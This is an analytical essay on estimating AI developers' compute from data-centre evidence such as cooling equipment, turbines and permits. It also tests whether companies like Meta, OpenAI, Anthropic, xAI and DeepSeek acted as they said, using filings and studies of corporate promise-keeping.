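3. Search local permit databases for the owner, who may use an unfamiliar name. In Southaven, Mississippi, a subsidiary called MZX Tech LLC is part of xAI's operation. State company registers can help to connect such names to a parent company.
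4. Look for the user in the filings of landlords, lenders and suppliers, and check that the place, the megawatts and the dates match.
5. Record how strong the link is. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, because it knows that Google owns the chips but not which part of Google uses them.

Repeated satellite images also show when construction starts or pauses. They show that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, a month before TD Cowen reported the cancelled leases.

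### Turning megawatts into chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment can be used to estimate how much power its computers use. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. An aerial photograph of one of Google's buildings in Omaha shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, close to the 211.7 megawatts calculated from the water flow in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute.

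Getting from a building's total power to its chips takes two divisions:

IT power = total power ÷ overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip

IT power is the power the computers draw. The overhead factor accounts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch normally assumes a factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The power needed per chip includes power for the rest of the server and the network.

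Epoch's best estimate of total power for a building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is 147 megawatts. Dividing by 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power. An Nvidia B200 chip draws up to 1.2 kilowatts in this kind of server, and Epoch multiplies that by 1.74 to allow for the equipment around it, giving 2.09 kilowatts per chip. The building could therefore hold about 50,000 chips.

Epoch estimates that its cooling model's figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. This factor is unrelated to the overhead, which also happens to be 1.4. The table applies that range to the Abilene building, counts each B200 as about 2.5 H100s, and estimates cost using Epoch's typical figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

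| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 75 MW | 105 MW | 147 MW |
| B200 chips | 36,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Equivalent in H100s | 91,000 | 127,000 | 178,000 |
| Cost of building and equipment | $2.9 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.6 billion |

The real range for Abilene is narrower, because Epoch has six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts. Crusoe, which developed the site, has said that each building can hold up to 50,000 chips. This figure fits the power estimates, but it isn't fully independent support for them, because Epoch calculated some of them from chip numbers.

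A wrong guess about the type of chip can throw off an estimate just as much. Anthropic's figures for Colossus 1 illustrate this, if the 300 megawatts means IT power. Assuming B200s gives an estimate of 144,000 chips, about 35% too few. An H100 needs only about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so assuming H100s gives 206,000, within about 6% of Anthropic's number. Most of the chips at Colossus 1 were evidently older ones.

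### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Colossus 1 also shows what an analyst can learn from permits and their absence. xAI began building in Memphis in spring 2024 and brought in gas turbines to supplement grid power. According to the *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), a complaint to the county health department, xAI had nearly 20 turbines by August, with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts, and had apparently not applied for any air permits.

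Allowing for overheads, 100 megawatts from the turbines would run about 49,000 H100s. A week later, Elon Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 was online. The site also had grid power, so the turbines don't disprove his announcement, but they gave analysts a reason to ask how many of the chips could run at once.

xAI applied for permits the following winter, about six months after the first turbines had started up, as Wittenberg (2025) reports in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. By then it had run as many as 35. Together they could generate up to 421 megawatts, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group that De Chant (2025) cites in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. In July 2025, the county approved 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. Thermal images taken that week showed 24 on the site, according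 to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.

An analyst who relied on the permit would have missed about 40% of the generating capacity, and before the winter would have found no application. But adding up every turbine is also misleading, because companies install spare generators and use some only until the grid connection is ready. The regional power authority had approved 150 megawatts of grid electricity for xAI in November 2024. With the turbines, that makes 571 megawatts, almost twice the 300 that Anthropic later gave for Colossus 1.

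xAI seems to have done the same thing in Southaven, just across the state line. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, describes a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP, which alleges that xAI installed and ran 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without the required permits. The turbines power Colossus 2. In autumn 2026, a federal judge refused requests from the US government and xAI to dismiss the case, but has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law. A complaint like this can give an analyst dates and equipment counts that no regulator has published, though it comes from an opponent with a case to win.

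The turbines are good evidence that xAI was in a hurry, because it accepted legal risk and public anger in two states to avoid waiting for the grid. The missing permits alone are weaker evidence. County officials in Memphis maintained that the turbines didn't need permits, so xAI may have thought it was following the rules. Neither the turbines nor the permits showed what the chips were for.

### How far to trust Epoch's estimates

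Epoch's cooling model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch could find the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch could find only another estimate, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that estimate. But Epoch had adjusted the model after seeing larger errors on the same data, so the model may be less accurate for a new site. Manufacturers' specifications leave room for errors of up to a factor of two.

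Epoch has published some of its mistakes. It once mistook the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for a more powerful type and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It also can't apply the model to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. This may help explain a disagreement reported in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Epoch found that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

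Epoch also misses many sites, especially those below 100 megawatts. It estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. An analyst therefore can't treat the combined capacity of a developer's known buildings as its total.

To estimate totals, Epoch combines its data centre research with financial filings, analysts' estimates and the developers' own statements about power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents:

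| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.3 |

The range for xAI is the narrowest, probably because it ran its chips at a few large sites that outsiders had studied closely. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips.

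The estimate for OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own statement that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that, so an analyst can't use the estimate to check that statement. The analyst would need a separate count based on buildings and suppliers.

### What the chips are doing

Investors have for years used satellite images to predict company results, with some success. Zsolt Katona and colleagues studied counts of cars outside 44 large American retailers. An investor who bought shares in retailers with unusually full car parks, and sold those with unusually empty ones, would have beaten the market by 4–5% in the three days around the companies' earnings announcements.

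That result is encouraging for forecasting revenue, but less so for inferring strategy. A full car park usually means more shoppers and more sales, but a full data centre could mean more customers, more research or a large training run. Data of this kind may also draw attention away from the long term. In 2024, Olivier Dessaint, Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard found that analysts with more exposure to social media data made better short-term forecasts and worse long-term ones.

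Images of a data center's exterior can't show how its chips are used, because the same chips can train a model one day and serve it the next. OpenAI's compute capacity tripled during 2025, and cameras could record the new sites going up. But Epoch estimates from reported spending that the share of OpenAI's compute going to research and development fell over the same period, from about three-quarters in 2024 to roughly half.

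A data center can change users without looking any different, as Colossus 1 did when Anthropic took over its capacity in May 2026. Outsiders learned of the change because Anthropic announced it. Similarly, they know that xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus II because SpaceX said so in its prospectus.

### Testing a reconstruction against the filing

Analysts can rarely check this kind of work against a company's own figures, but Anthropic's share sale made it possible. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Smalera (2026) tried to reconstruct the contents of the company's confidential draft S-1 from company announcements, press reports and SpaceX's prospectus. The piece appeared on June 4, 2026, three days after Anthropic announced the draft. Smalera wrote it for Augment, whose affiliate brokers shares in private companies. The table compares the reconstruction with Anthropic's October filing and its November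 amendment.

| Item | June reconstruction | Anthropic's filings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | Right |
| Second-quarter revenue | $10.9 billion, projected | $11.56 billion | 6% too low |
| Second-quarter operating profit | $559 million, projected | $974 million | Right about a profit, but 43% too low |
| Later quarters | Might not be profitable | $567 million operating loss in the third | Right |
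| SpaceX contract | $1.25 billion a month, over $40 billion in total | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion | Right in June, then out of date |
| Amazon contract | More than $100 billion over ten years | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | Right |
| Leased Google chips | About $36 billion of debt | $125.2 billion of chip rent over five years | Right about the debt, but saw only part of the plan |
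| Google cloud contract | Not listed | At least $114.5 billion, later $121.3 billion | Missed |
| Microsoft contract | Not listed | At least $44.9 billion | Missed |
| Control of the company | A trust will elect most of the board | The trust will, but the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote | Half right |

Newspapers had obtained the revenue figures from Anthropic's leaked investor documents, so the figures, impressive as they look, are mostly a test of whether Anthropic told its investors the truth. An analyst without the leak would have had a much harder time estimating revenue, because suppliers' filings show a developer's costs but not its sales, which are spread among thousands of customers who have no reason to report them.

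The SpaceX entry was a fairer test of counterparty filings, and its price was correct. But Smalera matched that price to Colossus 1 alone, with the 220,000 chips from Anthropic's announcement, although SpaceX's prospectus covered both sites. He also left out the 90-day exit, so the contract looked like a much firmer commitment than it was.

The biggest failure was in the total. The three deals on Smalera's list add up to about $180 billion, less than a third of the $587 billion in purchase commitments and unstarted leases that Anthropic had at June 30. The June 30 figure is the fair comparison because nobody could have found contracts that Anthropic had not yet signed.

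Smalera missed Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft, the two suppliers large enough to leave Anthropic's name out of their filings. He could have found the Microsoft deal anyway, because Anthropic had announced a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Google contract was harder to trace. Six weeks later, even after a much wider search of SEC filings, Cape Fear Advisors could describe it only as worth tens of billions of dollars, because Alphabet had included it in a much larger total.

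Smalera's discussion of who controls Anthropic contrasted its trust with the special shares that founders of other technology companies often keep. According to the cover of Anthropic's S-1, investors would have to accept both the trust and a founders' share. That share was to be issued just before the stock sale, so it was not in any public record in June. Mowshowitz concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

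These gaps would have affected conclusions about Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic was spreading its orders among several suppliers, and those that disclosed the least were among the most important. Amazon is by far the largest supplier in the June list, so an analyst could easily have inferred that Anthropic had committed itself to Amazon's chips. The October filing showed a slightly larger minimum commitment to Google, plus $125–150 billion of planned spending on capacity that uses Google's chips.

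## Cases in which declared and revealed strategy were compared

Developers don't list their intentions in filings, so an analyst has to put a developer's statements and spending in date order and see which changed first. The two may disagree for any of four reasons.

| Reason for the gap | What the analyst should find |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | The developer was already acting against its words when it spoke |
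| Change of mind | Its actions matched its words at first, then changed |
| Forced change | An outside event came first and left it little choice |
| Misreading | The original statement was narrower than observers thought |

Several can apply at once. Insincerity is the hardest to establish because it depends on what someone believed at the time, which usually only a private document or a witness can show.

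### Meta and open weights

On July 23, 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 with open weights, so anyone could download and run the model. Mark Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a letter published the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and they were largely commercial. Meta didn't want to depend on a rival's closed model, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. It also didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away would cost it less than it would cost OpenAI.

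Meta's capital expenditure then rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. After Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory, bought a stake in Scale AI and offered researchers very high pay.

An observer that summer could safely have concluded that Meta wanted a leading model. The spending didn't show whether Meta would share it, because a laboratory costs the same either way. Zuckerberg's reasons for sharing models were a better guide. They depended on Meta having little to lose, which would be less true of a model that had cost this much and might be ahead of its rivals. He had also told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he hadn't committed to releasing everything, and would hold back a model if sharing it seemed irresponsible.

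Zuckerberg explained the new position in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence". He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. When Meta released Muse Spark the following spring, it kept the weights private but said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta appears to have changed its mind about releasing open weights. It had released both Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 that way, and Zuckerberg signalled the change about eight months before Muse Spark. Observers who took the 2024 letter as a permanent promise also missed the exceptions he made in the interview.

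It is less clear that safety was the reason. If it was, Meta should keep sharing its weaker models and hold back only those with dangerous abilities, but if the reason was commercial, it should hold back anything a competitor could use. One model's release terms aren't enough to tell which reason applies, so an analyst has to compare the terms of later releases. Meta's underlying goal may not have changed. PitchBook interprets Muse Spark's low price as an attempt to turn AI models into a cheap commodity, and giving models away had the same effect.

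### OpenAI and advertising

Sources disagree about when Sam Altman made his best-known remarks on advertising. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) puts them at Harvard in October 2024. But May is more likely, because Harvard Magazine (2024) reports that he spoke in the university's Memorial Church on May 1, 2024, and DT Next's essay *For whose sake* (2025) places the remarks in that church in the spring. The date matters because an analyst testing whether Altman was insincere needs to know what OpenAI was already doing when he spoke.

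Altman said he hated ads and found the idea of combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling". He argued that they set a company's interests against those of its users. But he said he would use them as a "last resort" if nothing else could give everyone access to good services. A year earlier, he had told US legislators that OpenAI wouldn't rule out ads, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*.

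In May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its consumer and business products. She had helped build Facebook's advertising business and then led the grocery delivery company Instacart, which also sells ads. That September, OpenAI posted a job for an engineer to build tools to run marketing campaigns. Some reporters took the listing as a sign that ChatGPT would carry ads, although OpenAI could have needed those tools to buy advertising for itself. The same month, the newsletter *Sources* reported that Simo was looking for someone to lead an advertising team.

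By then an observer should have thought ads likely. Simo's appointment was ambiguous evidence, because she had run whole products as well as ad sales, but OpenAI had few other reasons to look for an advertising chief. The history of similar companies was perhaps a better guide than anything OpenAI said or did. Google's founders wrote in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines against their users, and Google began selling search ads two years later. The essay in DT Next called OpenAI's choice "very cynical" months before ChatGPT carried any ads.

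On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans. It promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and away from sensitive topics, according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Altman explained that many people wanted to use a lot of AI without paying for it. Anthropic then ran commercials showing chatbots that slipped sales pitches into their advice. Altman replied in a post that OpenAI would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

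Critics thought the reason was money. NYU Stern cites internal projections, obtained by The Information, of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Is Spiraling* adds that growth in paid subscriptions had slowed in important markets. To cover that loss, OpenAI would have needed either about 146 million more subscribers paying $8 a month for a year, even if serving them cost nothing, or about $14 a year in advertising revenue from each of its roughly one billion users.

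Altman's account and the critics' are compatible, since a company that loses money on free users can't serve them forever. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had run out of other options. It announced the ads on the same day that it brought its $8 plan, first sold in India the previous August, to the United States. So it didn't wait to see whether a cheaper subscription would be enough there. It also wasn't about to run out of money, because Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion the next month.

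OpenAI therefore chose to make the change, though under pressure, and "last resort" no longer accurately described its approach. Altman may still have been describing his view honestly in May 2024, when OpenAI had no publicly known advertising business. OpenAI began showing the ads in February 2026, and Tubefilter reported that it was asking brands for high prices. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers is firmer than anything Altman said at Harvard, so breaking it would be better evidence of bad faith than introducing ads was.

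### Anthropic and the pace of development

Anthropic's critics and defenders often reach different conclusions because they start from different statements. The oldest is in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, where Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. The passage was about publishing, and Anthropic argued in the same document that some safety research needed the most advanced models, but many readers took the passage as a promise never to push the frontier forward.

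A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it wanted to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. An observer who had read both documents could have predicted that Anthropic would try to overtake its rivals, as it did with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic was planning to compete at about the time it published the statement, so a change of mind doesn't explain the gap between the statement and the plan. Either readers mistook a narrow promise for a broad one, or Anthropic was happy to let them. Some people say they heard a stronger promise in private, but outsiders can't check this.

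Anthropic's commitment to pause was much clearer. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it undertook to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic thus presents its change of mind as partly forced. It already had powerful rivals when it made the commitment, but by 2026 keeping it would have meant giving up far more.

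In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software. Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, and expected to slow or pause too if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

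In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed at once to the first step, whatever its rivals did. Amodei added that pacing didn't mean halting training.

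Anthropic's compute commitments had grown to about $900 billion by November. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, compared these contracts with the calls for restraint. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his nine complaints, which also cover the chip team, the heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, the weakened scaling policy and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

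Amodei replied that the chip team, the contracts and the research spending were ordinary business and came before the call for pacing. This is a fair answer if the call meant is the September essay, at least for the chip team, which Anthropic had confirmed in August, but it is weaker for the June call, because Anthropic made or amended about $245 billion of its agreements after June 30. He accepted that the company could have handled some of the other matters better.

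The contracts make a slowdown more expensive, since much of the money is due whether or not Anthropic keeps growing. They don't prove that Anthropic opposes one, because it could use the chips to serve customers while developing new models more slowly. The prospectus contains more direct evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Amodei had written a month earlier that developers should pursue this "very carefully, if at all".

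#### The critics' statement

From the start, some observers doubted Anthropic's calls for a slowdown. In Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of promoting an option it didn't plan to take, with its share sale in mind. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that the June call came only days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for that sale. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader can gain from a slowdown that holds everyone in place, so its call for one is weak evidence of sincerity.

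The criticism became much more prominent on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that favour it. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible signed the statement.

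Anthropic's own documents support the charge that it is racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. It is also on record that Anthropic weakened its pledge, but saying it did so "quietly" is unfair because the company published the new policy and explained it to a magazine.

The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Calvin objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version. By late November he wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

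The charge about branding applies better to recruitment than to the share sale. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the company played down safety in the prospectus.

#### Anthropic's case for coordination

Anthropic had already answered the central charge in June, arguing that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead and development would continue. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Checking would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Even some critics doubt rivals would agree. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who later signed the statement, told Scientific American there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

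The reply is serious, but it is in tension with Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's good practices. If they copy its safeguards, they might also copy a pause. Both claims can be true if rivals copy only the practices that don't put them at much of a disadvantage. Using outside evaluators may help a company recruit staff without losing much revenue, while a pause could make it lose the lead.

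A conditional promise is also difficult to test, because a company that would honour it and one that would break it both keep building while their rivals do. The contracts therefore can't show which kind of company Anthropic is, and an analyst has to look at what it gives up without waiting for rivals to do the same. Amodei's list, as Mowshowitz summarises it, includes strict filters against biological misuse, the delay of Claude Mythos Preview, a dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

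Anthropic made a further small concession on November 30 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

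The delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters. If growth continued at that pace and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue would be about $2.4 billion lower each quarter. The cost is probably smaller, since existing models also attract new customers. Investors didn't seem worried, as the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though possibly for another reason. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

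Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is a much smaller sacrifice than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for a law that would bind everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Anthropic's waits would then add up to 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the law. One would expect this difference from a company that wants a slowdown but doesn't want to fall behind. However, a company that only wanted to appear cautious might have chosen the same short wait.

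Anthropic's declared position has also moved. In June it said it expected to join a temporary pause if others verifiably did. In November Amodei wrote that he continued to think "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted to slow it down. He may have meant a general halt rather than a brief coordinated pause, but an analyst testing whether Anthropic keeps its word should first ask which statement still applies.

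### xAI and its rivals' models

In July 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI aimed to have the equivalent of 50 million H100s running within five years. The company had already built Colossus in Memphis very quickly and used it to train its Grok models. It was also building Colossus II nearby. An observer could reasonably have concluded that xAI wanted to train larger models than anyone else, and to do it sooner.

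In May 2026, after absorbing xAI, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Epoch AI describes an overhaul of the company's business model, with Google as another customer. The site's 220,000 chips were equivalent to at least 36% of the computing power that Epoch estimates xAI was using at the end of 2025. Counting the newer chips at their full computing power would raise the share.

SpaceX may have been able to spare the older site because Grok 5 was training at Colossus II, but it also rented Anthropic some capacity at Colossus II. Money was probably part of the reason for the rental. Bloomberg had reported that xAI used up $7.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or about $870 million a month, and Anthropic's original rent was $1.25 billion a month.

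There is little sign that xAI was insincere, because it had trained its own models at Colossus for well over a year before renting it out. The financial pressure was real, but SpaceX had other ways to raise money and was about to sell shares to the public. Renting out Colossus was therefore most likely a change of plan that high rents made attractive.

Observers had also treated the chips as a firmer commitment than they were. A company that builds a factory for one product loses heavily if it drops the product, but a company with a data centre can rent it to a competitor, sometimes at a profit. When chips are scarce, buying them shows that a developer expects someone to need them, but the developer may not care much whether that is itself or another company.

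By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was apparently providing more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX can take its chips back from Anthropic at short notice, so it would be rash to conclude that the company has given up on leading models. That conclusion will become much stronger if SpaceX keeps letting Anthropic use the chips while Grok falls behind.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3. The company reported that training had taken 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. It said this figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

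DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips by 2021. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek didn't confirm the estimate.

Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million as the cost of building a leading AI model. On January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek's app had become popular in the United States, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Some investors concluded that developers would need far fewer chips than they had thought. Others saw the hardware estimates and concluded that DeepSeek had lied.

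Both groups could have avoided the mistake by reading DeepSeek's description of what the cost figure covered. A run of that length would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, as SemiAnalysis estimated, the run used about 0.6% of the chip-hours available in a year. The run could therefore have cost little even if DeepSeek had a large stock of chips.

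Later evidence allows a rough estimate of what the figure left out. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the companies Denain and Wu compared (9.6% to 22.6%), a $5.6 million run implies about $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute in total. That is still far less than $1.6 billion, but servers last for several years, and DeepSeek also used its chips to develop other models and serve customers. The hedge fund may have used some for trading.

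The case is therefore mostly a misreading, though DeepSeek gained from the publicity and had no reason to correct it quickly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He clearly wanted more chips, and the hardware estimates are consistent with that.

Some headlines made the same mistake in September 2025, when DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on training its reasoning model R1. They presented this as the cost of the whole model, but DeepSeek had built R1 on top of V3. The two training runs together cost almost $5.9 million, which again excludes experiments.

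### OpenAI and scaling

OpenAI's stated belief in scaling, the idea that models improve as developers train them with more compute, matched its spending. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. In January 2020 its researchers published measurements showing that language models improved predictably with more compute, more data and larger size. Harvard Magazine reports that Altman later said he would found OpenAI as a for-profit company if he could return to 2015.

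OpenAI's spending followed its declared strategy. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, much of which OpenAI spent on Microsoft's cloud. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power then grew roughly 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

An observer in 2019 could have predicted that OpenAI would buy a lot of computing power, though few would have guessed how much. Today its total computing power is weaker evidence of a belief in scaling than it seems, because a company with a billion users would need many chips even if it thought larger training runs were pointless. The amount used for R&D is a better test. R&D's share fell from about 74% to roughly half in 2025, but OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4.5-fold that year, so the amount going to R&D still roughly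 tripled. This estimate is approximate because it applies shares of the whole year's spending to computing power measured at the end of the year.

OpenAI used most of its R&D compute for experiments in 2024, so the growth in its compute doesn't prove that it thought size was all that mattered. It may also have wanted to try many more ideas at once. OpenAI also had a motive to emphasize the high cost of computing, because that cost was its justification for taking investors' money. Even so, it said it needed billions of dollars before it had them, and then spent the money largely as it had said it would.

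## Guarding against false findings

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often a developer's actions depart from its words, because most became famous when something surprising happened. Suppose developers make 200 public promises and break 30 (15%). Journalists cover 20 of the broken promises but only 17 of the 170 kept ones. A reader who relied on the press would conclude that developers break 54% of their promises (20 of 37). An analyst should therefore look for studies that also counted kept promises.

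### How often words and actions part

Some of the best evidence that companies don't always carry out the plans they announce comes from share buybacks. A company announces that it will buy back some of its own shares, the share price usually rises, and the company may then buy only a few shares or none. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In an average year with a plan in force, a company bought about 9% of the shares available under it. Under plans from the previous ten years, companies had bought about 43% on average. Westphal and Zajac had earlier found that 54% of long-term incentive plans for chief executives never granted any shares.

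Companies bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance from having been there longer than most directors. They also bought less when they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own plans. A company bought about two percentage points less each year if those other companies had bought nothing than if they had bought everything they announced. An analyst judging a promise from Meta could ask who there can overrule Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes.

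A company that doesn't finish a buyback may have announced it in good faith, because buyback plans don't set exact purchase dates and the company may later need the cash. A study of more than 7,600 programmes, described by the University of Illinois, found that companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through.

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American companies told investors about AI with how many AI staff they employed between 2016 and 2024. Li measured talk by the AI terms in managers' prepared remarks to investors, and staffing by the AI terms in employees' job descriptions. When a company talked more about AI than usual, it didn't employ more AI staff over the next two years. Staffing predicted later AI patents, but talk did not. In a later summary, Li reports 246 cases in which a company described plans to develop AI itself and then hired nobody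 to do so for two years. Li left out technology companies, so these results may not hold for AI developers.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites two studies of Chinese markets that found a large gap between AI talk and AI activity in 12–15% of cases. Such a figure depends heavily on how large a gap had to be for the researchers to count it.

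Companies can report more actual use of AI even as the share of their AI passages describing it falls. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined the filings of S&P 500 companies. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI rose from 29 to 185 per 100 filings, while passages describing AI already in use rose from about 8 to 25, so the share describing actual use fell from 26% to 13%. Karasan used a language model to sort the passages, then compared a sample of 1,000 with human annotations. The model had missed almost half of the passages about actual use, so an analyst who uses a model to sort job listings or filings should also check a sample against human annotations.

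Studies of AI developers' own promises report more failures, partly because some studies count missing evidence as failure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their eight commitments to the White House, using 30 yes-or-no questions answered from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish their security measures, so some that scored zero probably kept their word. The scoring also accepted companies' own accounts, which could make other scores too high.

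It is easier to check whether a company has published a document. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks. Eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

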